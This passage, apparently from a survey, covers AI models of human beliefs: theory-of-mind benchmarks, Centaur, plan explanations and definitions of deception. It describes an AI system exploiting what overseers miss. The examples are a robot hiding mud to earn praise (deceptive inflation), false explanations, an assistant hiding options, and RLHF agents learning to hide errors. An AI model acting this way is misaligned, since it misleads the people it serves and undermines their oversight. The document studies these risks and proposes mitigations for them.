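Each participant had only one conversation, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues want to study how beliefs about an AI change over longer periods. Vafa and colleagues expect people to generalise differently as they learn more about language models. Both studies used models that are very old by 2026 standards, so their percentages may no longer hold. A study could follow the same people for several months and ask only a random half of them about their beliefs at each stage. If that half began using the AI differently from the rest, the questions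 would have changed what the researchers were trying to measure.

### Simulated participants

Measuring people's beliefs is slow, and a developer would need to repeat it for every new system. It would be much easier if a language model could predict those beliefs instead.

Vafa and colleagues had several language models predict whether seeing one answer would change a person's belief about another question. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, BERT, a small model from 2018, scored 0.81. GPT-4 scored 0.64, barely above the 0.60 of a formula that used only whether the first answer was right. But BERT had been trained on 18,480 examples of people's judgements, while GPT-4 was given ten in its prompt. Data about how people form these beliefs seems to have mattered more than the size of the model. This fits the finding that language models overestimate how rational people are.

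*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on human behaviour in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicts a participant's next choice from their choices so far.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) object that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than acting like the person. In one of their tasks, a player repeatedly chooses between two options. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds these rates swap without warning. Suppose a person switches options only once in 100 rounds, after round 55. A model that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice is right 98 times out of 99, but it would never switch if it had to play the game itself.

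When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play on its own, it adapted only weakly to the swap. It repeated one choice throughout some runs and appeared to choose at random in others. Llama 3.1 without the extra training was worse at prediction in this task but adapted more like their simulated learner. In a second task, which was part of Centaur's training, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model did, but didn't show this pattern when it played. It also made many more errors than people did in a card-sorting task that it hadn't trained on.

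A simulated evaluator that predicts a person's rating of one program from her ratings of earlier ones might not have this problem, because her real ratings keep correcting it. A simulation of how her trust in a coding agent develops over a month would have to continue from its own earlier guesses, which Centaur did badly. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more optimistic about Centaur, saying that data from such models is often hard to distinguish from human behaviour. It also says researchers must keep checking any simulator against human data that it hasn't seen.

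*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition and could be trained to fit almost any data with regular patterns, whether or not they came from people. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted human responses with 64% accuracy but artificial ones with only 35%. This shows that training made Centaur specific to people, but not that it works by representing what they believe. Good predictions would be enough for planning an experiment, but Centaur predicts only a person's next choice, not the belief behind it.

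### Theory-of-mind tests for language models

Tests of theory of mind are meant to show whether a model can work out what someone believes. Most are written versions of the story about Murat's chocolate, and recent models do well on them. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), five models or settings estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers after someone had moved an object in her absence. Across 1,350 trials, GPT-5 was nearly perfect. GPT-4o gave the right container a likelihood of only 43% when the story didn't reveal where the object had gone, and about 77% when it did. On the false-belief stories in one part of *OmniToM* (2026), GPT-5 scored 88.9, Gemini 2.5 Flash 96.3 and the smaller Gemma 3 27B 48.3.

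Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, argue that these benchmarks leave out the most important part, which is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to others. They call this functional theory of mind, and they call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind. We can usually assume that people who have one also have the other, so that someone who is sure her opponent in rock-paper-scissors will play rock, for example, will play paper.

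Riemer and colleagues tested whether language models do the same by having them play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a model that chose evenly among the three moves would average 1 point per round below the best possible score. The table compares three language models with a simple program that learns from a table of past moves. The last column shows how each player would have done had it always chosen the best reply to its own predictions.

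| Player | Correct predictions | Points lost per round | Points lost if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 almost always predicted its opponent's next move correctly but played as if it had made no prediction. Putting the prediction in the prompt didn't solve the problem. Even when Riemer and colleagues told the newer Llama 3 70B exactly what its opponent would do next, it lost 0.24 points per round.

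Conversely, the model in the last row, which was trained to reason before answering, played very well but predicted its opponent poorly. It also did badly at this game when its opponent responded to its moves, losing 0.91 points per round. A good score on one ability is therefore little evidence of a good score on the other.

These models are old, and Riemer and colleagues tested only open ones. But a milder version of the gap still exists in 2026, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved more of Ruan and colleagues' tasks when the prompt told it to work out what the user believed. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) moves further from question-and-answer testing by examining whether models can plan and act to give others a particular belief.

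Language models can be inconsistent even outside games. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o came close to human judgements in a simple task but failed at a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of an agent's actions also often failed to match the beliefs it inferred for that agent. A learner that takes beliefs from one prompt and predicted ratings from another may therefore combine answers that don't describe the same person.

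Literal theory of mind may be enough for a simulated evaluator. Riemer and colleagues accept that some applications need only predictions, and a simulated evaluator doesn't have to respond to anyone. But it does have to make human mistakes, and models score higher on the usual tests by avoiding them. For example, people who know where an object is tend to overestimate how likely others are to look there, an error known as the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 didn't make this error in the container stories, which is good for an assistant but would make a simulated person less realistic.

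### What people fail to notice

In the story tests, the model can learn from the text what each character missed. For example, Murat didn't see the chocolate being moved because he had left the room. *PICTURE* (2026) improves models' answers by making characters' lack of knowledge more explicit, which works because the information is already in the story. But when a reviewer reads a program, there is no record of what she missed. The security hole was on her screen, but whether she noticed it depends on how tired she was, how long the file was and what she was looking for.

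Human writing contains little evidence about which flaws reviewers miss, because reviewers comment only on the flaws they find. A language model can therefore learn a lot about what reviewers say without learning what they tend to miss.

A model of reviewers may predict most of their ratings from how tidy a program looks alone, without being able to distinguish reviewers who missed a flaw from those who saw it and didn't mind.

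An experiment could test this by changing what people notice while keeping the program the same. Researchers would prepare three versions of each program: one without a flaw, one with a planted flaw, and one with the same flaw on a highlighted line. Each reviewer would see only one version of a program and use the tickets described above to bet on whether it passes a hidden set of tests. A separate group would bet after reading an explanation of the flaw.

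Suppose reviewers give a sound program an 80% chance of passing, and those who know about the flaw give the flawed one 30%. If one reviewer in ten notices the flaw without help, the average bet on the flawed version is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75%. If nine in ten notice it once the line is highlighted, the average falls to 35%. The researchers can calculate from these averages what share of reviewers noticed the flaw, without asking them what they saw and so prompting them to look again.

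The language model would see the same programs and predict the average bet on each version.

| | No flaw | Flaw | Flaw highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80% | 75% | 35% |
| Model that assumes reviewers notice whatever it notices | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Model that has learned only the overall average | 63% | 63% | 63% |

A model that represents what reviewers miss should reproduce the first row. But a weak model could also reproduce it by overlooking the flaw itself until somebody highlights it, so the researchers should count only flaws that the model finds when it reviews the unhighlighted program. They should also compare the model with a simple formula based on the program's length and the flaw's position. If the formula predicts the bets just as well, the model's success is weak evidence that it represents anything about the reviewer.

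The test should include kinds of flaws and reviewers that the model has never seen, and the model should make separate predictions for beginners and experts. Some reviewers should come back after learning which of their bets they lost. They would probably check more carefully for the flaws they had missed, and a model that had only memorised how often people overlook each kind of flaw would fail to predict that change.

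## Correcting people's beliefs and exploiting them

Suppose the robot's owner doesn't mind it crossing the rug as long as its wheels are clean. It comes in from the garden with muddy wheels, and she doesn't notice the mud. As before, she gains 10 points when the robot reaches the door and loses 1 for each step it takes, and it can cross the rug in four steps or go round it in six. She loses 6 points if it gets mud on the rug.

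| Route | Value as she sees it | Real value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Across the rug | 6 | 0 |
| Round the rug | 4 | 4 |

The robot goes round, and she complains that it should have gone straight across. If it took the complaint at face value, it would conclude that she would rather have mud on the rug than wait for two more steps. A robot that knows what she believes can do one of three things:

- Interpret the complaint in light of her mistake. She was comparing two clean routes, so she has shown only that she dislikes detours, and the robot keeps its earlier estimate of how much she minds mud.
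- Correct the mistake. The robot tells her that its wheels are muddy, and she now prefers the detour too.
- Exploit the mistake. Next time, the robot crosses where the pattern is dark enough to hide the mud, and she gives it 6 points for a route that is worth 0 to her. This is an example of deceptive inflation.

Most of the methods described so far interpret people's signals without changing their beliefs. That may be enough when a person only gives feedback. But an owner who still thinks the wheels are clean might use the remote control to drive the robot across the rug. Correcting her belief would prevent this, although it takes some of her attention and works only if she believes the robot. Legible motion and feedback to biased teachers are also ways to correct beliefs.

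### Explaining a plan in the person's own model

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, work out which facts a robot should tell someone who can't see the point of its plan. The robot and the person each have a model of the task, which contains the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. The plan is the cheapest one in the robot's model but not in the person's. An explanation is a set of changes to the person's model, and each change must bring it closer to the robot's, so the robot can't tell her anything that is false in its own model. The explanation is complete if

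cost of the plan in her updated model = lowest cost of any plan in her updated model

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of changes that achieves this.

Suppose the owner is wrong about two more things. She thinks the robot's battery is full, but it is half full, and she thinks a five-step route through the kitchen is open, but a box is blocking it. To justify the detour, the robot has to tell her about both the mud and the box, because she would expect it to go through the kitchen if she knew only about the mud, and to cross the rug if she knew only about the box. The minimal explanation is therefore that the wheels are muddy and a box is blocking the kitchen, and it doesn't need to include the battery.

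To find such an explanation, the algorithm starts from the person's model and tries changes until the plan becomes optimal. In simulated planetary rover problems, correcting one or two of the ten differences was enough. In logistics problems, the robot had to mention at least four of the five differences. The search can also be slow. With ten differences, some block-stacking problems took nearly two hours.

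A minimal explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. Someone who knows none of this will wonder why the robot tucks in its arm, and telling her that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify the plan. But if she later finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso, she will expect a separate action for that, and the plan will look wrong. The short explanation was true, but it worked partly because she was still wrong about other things. They also define a longer type of explanation that stays valid whatever else she learns about how the robot works.

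A follow-up, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (2018), tested these ideas on people. In the first part, 22 people played a rescue robot and justified its routes by marking changes on a teammate's outdated map. Most marked every difference between that map and the robot's. When asked to use as little information as possible, most gave minimal explanations, which shows that people can produce them but not that they would do so unprompted.

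In the second part, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of the robot's routes was the best one or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one and gave up 5 to get an explanation. People who had asked for an explanation usually judged correctly. The analysis covers only those people, so it doesn't show how much the explanations helped. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) adds that the same plan can have several minimal explanations, and that users don't value them equally.

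A robot can also avoid explaining itself by doing what the person expects. In the study, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and took an average of 2.5 corrections to explain. The routes that looked best on the commander's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. People still asked for an explanation of these routes about a third of the time.

The method assumes that the robot knows the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the robot can. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the first assumption unrealistic for assistive robots, because it would be cumbersome for people to describe everything they believe.

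The method is honest only because every change must match the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule a robot could give explanations it knows to be false, and these may even be shorter. The robot needs two facts to justify its detour round the rug, but it could instead claim that it had a parcel to collect on the way. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) considers such white lies in a rescue scenario, where an honest explanation has to mention every pile of rubble on the expected route. The commanders in the user study would probably have accepted false map changes as readily as true ones, since they had no other way to check the map.

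### What counts as deception

In 2023, Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli proposed a definition of deception that refers only to behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise it as follows. A system deceives a person about a claim if

- the system intentionally causes the person's decision;
- the person has a false belief about the claim;
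- the system does not believe the claim.

An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim is false. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting as it does, so it would be willing to act differently if the outcome were certain anyway.

Their example meets all three conditions. An army is strong 90% of the time, and its enemy wants to attack only if the army is weak. A weak army would prefer to retreat, but it defends its position so that the enemy will think it is strong. It would retreat if the enemy were certain not to attack, which shows that it defends in order to prevent an attack. The enemy acts as though the army were strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that the army was weak.

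The definition gives a less obvious answer when the robot crosses the rug with muddy wheels and says nothing. Its owner praises it and leaves the rug as it is. She would have cleaned the rug if she had seen the mud, so she falsely believes that it is clean. The robot doesn't believe this, so whether it deceived her depends on why it kept quiet. If it would have been willing to tell her about the mud had she been certain to praise it anyway, it kept quiet to get the praise, and this is deception. If it is programmed never to speak after ten at night, it would have kept quiet whatever she did, so this is not deception, even though her belief is just as false.

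A helpful simplification can also be deceptive if it affects the listener's decision. Suppose the robot tells her, "I can't cross the rug with muddy wheels." It can, but it would leave mud. If she would have sent it round anyway, the difference between "can't" and "shouldn't" doesn't affect her decision, so by this definition she doesn't count as believing that the robot is unable to cross. But if the robot is carrying medicine she needs urgently, she might accept a dirty rug. The same sentence is then deceptive if the robot says it to stop her from sending it across, even though it was trying to protect her rug, because the definition doesn't require a selfish motive or any harm.

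### Hiding information from someone with the same goals

An AI system whose goals exactly match a person's can still have a reason to hide information from her. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study assistance games in which the human and the AI may each see only part of the environment. They define an action as interfering with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but left her better informed.

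In one example, a user lists the available versions of CUDA, the graphics-card software, and picks one to install. Only the assistant knows which versions work with her other software. It can't tell her, but it can remove versions from the list. If three of the six available versions work, she has a 50% chance of picking one that works from the full list. If the assistant hides the three that don't work, she is certain to succeed. In this game, every optimal pair of strategies involves the assistant hiding something.

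The assistant needs to hide versions only because it knows something it can't tell her any other way. Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal solution without interference always exists if the assistant has no private information or can send the human unlimited messages without penalty. They still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

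Hiding the incompatible versions helps the user whether or not she knows about it, but her beliefs depend on whether she knows the assistant's policy. If she knows that it removes incompatible versions, she can tell from the shortened list which versions work, which makes it more useful to her than the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who knows the AI's policy can form calibrated beliefs even when the AI interferes with what she sees, meaning that things she considers 70% likely are true 70% of the time. The same holds if she only has a calibrated estimate of how likely each policy is. They therefore call the behaviour interference rather than deception.

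A user who takes the list at face value will think the missing versions are unavailable. The assistant has then deceived her by Ward and colleagues' definition, because it wanted to influence her choice, it knew the missing versions were available, and she might have picked one of them if she had known too. The false belief does her no harm until she uses it for something else, such as telling a colleague with different software that a version isn't available. Few users are likely to know an assistant's policy well enough to avoid such mistakes.

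Emmons and colleagues describe two other reasons an assistant might interfere. One is to learn what the user prefers. In their example, a user has to choose between two computers that are both built for ordinary processing. The assistant makes one look as if it were built for graphics processing, so that her choice will reveal which kind she prefers. It would have no reason to do this if she could tell it her preference.

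The assistant may also hide information to prevent errors. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 to her, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so she values that setting at 4 on average. With β at 1, the Boltzmann formula gives these results:

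| What she reads | How often she picks the better setting | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 98% | 3.93 |
| Manual | 73% if it is worth 1, 99.9% if it is worth 7 | 3.86 |

The assistant should therefore show her the summary. This isn't deception, because it leaves her uncertain about the values without giving her a false belief. The summary helps by hiding how little the choice sometimes matters. The benefit is small, and it depends on the assumption that people choose carelessly when little is at stake.

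In a simulation by Emmons and colleagues, simulated users chose one of five products, and the assistant could hide some of them. When users chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which amounts to choosing for them. When they chose more reliably, hiding too many products wasted information that only they had. An assistant that underestimates its user's judgement could hide options that she would have judged well. The researchers haven't tested their results on people.

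### Whether better models of beliefs make manipulation easier

*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) describes a risk in giving language models a better understanding of people's beliefs. An assistant that can tell what a user already knows can save her time by leaving it out of an explanation, but it could use the same ability to leave out whatever might change her mind. She probably wouldn't notice, so she couldn't object. Street expects the risk to increase as models' inferences become more accurate and involve more levels of belief, but also acknowledges large benefits, such as working out what a user means by a vague request.

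Some evidence supports this concern. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 could carry out deception strategies, whereas a version of GPT-3 failed even in simple scenarios. But GPT-4 was better at many things, so the comparison doesn't show that a better grasp of people's beliefs was responsible. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) finds that models match people on some tests, but that their abilities remain limited and unreliable.

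In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) tested the effect of modelling a listener more directly. They had a small language model generate possible objections to a claim, and trained a separate module to predict how far the listener agreed with each one. The resulting three-billion-parameter system was more persuasive than much larger models such as GPT-4o, with a relative gain of 39.4%. The listeners were other language models, so people might respond differently. Persuasion also isn't necessarily harmful. When the owner insists that the robot's wheels are clean, the robot can correct her more easily if it knows why she thinks so.

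One reply to the objection is that interpreting feedback correctly removes the reward for misleading people. Suppose the owner gives 6 points to a muddy crossing because she missed the mud. Lang and Forré propose that the learner account for what she believed, so it treats the 6 points as her score for a clean crossing. If it has learned from other feedback that she deducts 6 points for mud, it scores the muddy crossing at 0 and trains the robot to go round the mud.

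An example from Emmons and colleagues supports the same conclusion. An assistant has to install CUDA on a machine whose log is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, she does best not to run it, and gets 0. The assistant shares her reward, so it turns on the log before installing CUDA. She then runs the experiment only if the installation succeeded, and gets 0.5 on average. In the similar example from Lang, Foote and colleagues, RLHF taught the agent to hide its errors.

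This reply depends on the learner modelling her beliefs correctly. If it wrongly assumes that she suspected mud, it may conclude that she doesn't mind mud and train the robot to cross. Training also tends to produce behaviour that exploits such errors, because that behaviour scores well. Even a correct model helps her only if the system is trained to serve her. A company that wants to sell her a new rug could use the same model to mislead her.

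Another reply is that a system can mislead people without modelling their beliefs, so refusing to model them doesn't guarantee that it won't. The simulated robot hand misled its evaluators although nobody had given it a model of their beliefs. A household robot could likewise learn by trial and error that crossing the dark part of the rug earns more praise. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) makes a similar claim about persuasion in its title.

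People disagree about whether to call this deception. *Understanding Large Language Models* cites the view that a deceiver must understand that others can have false beliefs. A robot without a mud sensor could still deceive its owner under the behavioural definition. It crosses the rug to get her praise, and she wrongly believes that the rug is clean. The robot doesn't share that belief, because it behaves the same way whether or not there is mud.

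But this reply doesn't show that a model of people's beliefs adds no danger. A robot that learns by trial and error has to leave mud in many places before it finds out where its owner doesn't look. One that knows what she pays attention to could leave mud where she won't notice on its first try, or in a house it has never been in. To measure the difference, researchers would have to test the same system with and without such a model on human participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) offers a way to measure the result. Its nine studies, with 10,101 participants, count how often a language model uses manipulative cues and separately measure whether it changes people's beliefs or behaviour. Both measures are needed because a system that understands its listener well may be able to manipulate them with few obvious cues.

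Developers could try to prevent manipulation by training a system as if it had no influence on people's decisions. Sahbane and colleagues tested this in two simple games, and it prevented deception. But in one game, the only way to score was to give the other player useful information, and the system learned nothing. Trained this way, the robot would likewise have no incentive to tell its owner about its muddy wheels.

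Another method checked each new policy against the definition of deception and rejected any that met it. This produced the best honest policy in both games. But each game lasted only one round, and the method had to check every possible situation, which might not be feasible in larger problems. It also had to work out what the other player believed, so a developer using it on a household robot would need a model of the owner's beliefs.
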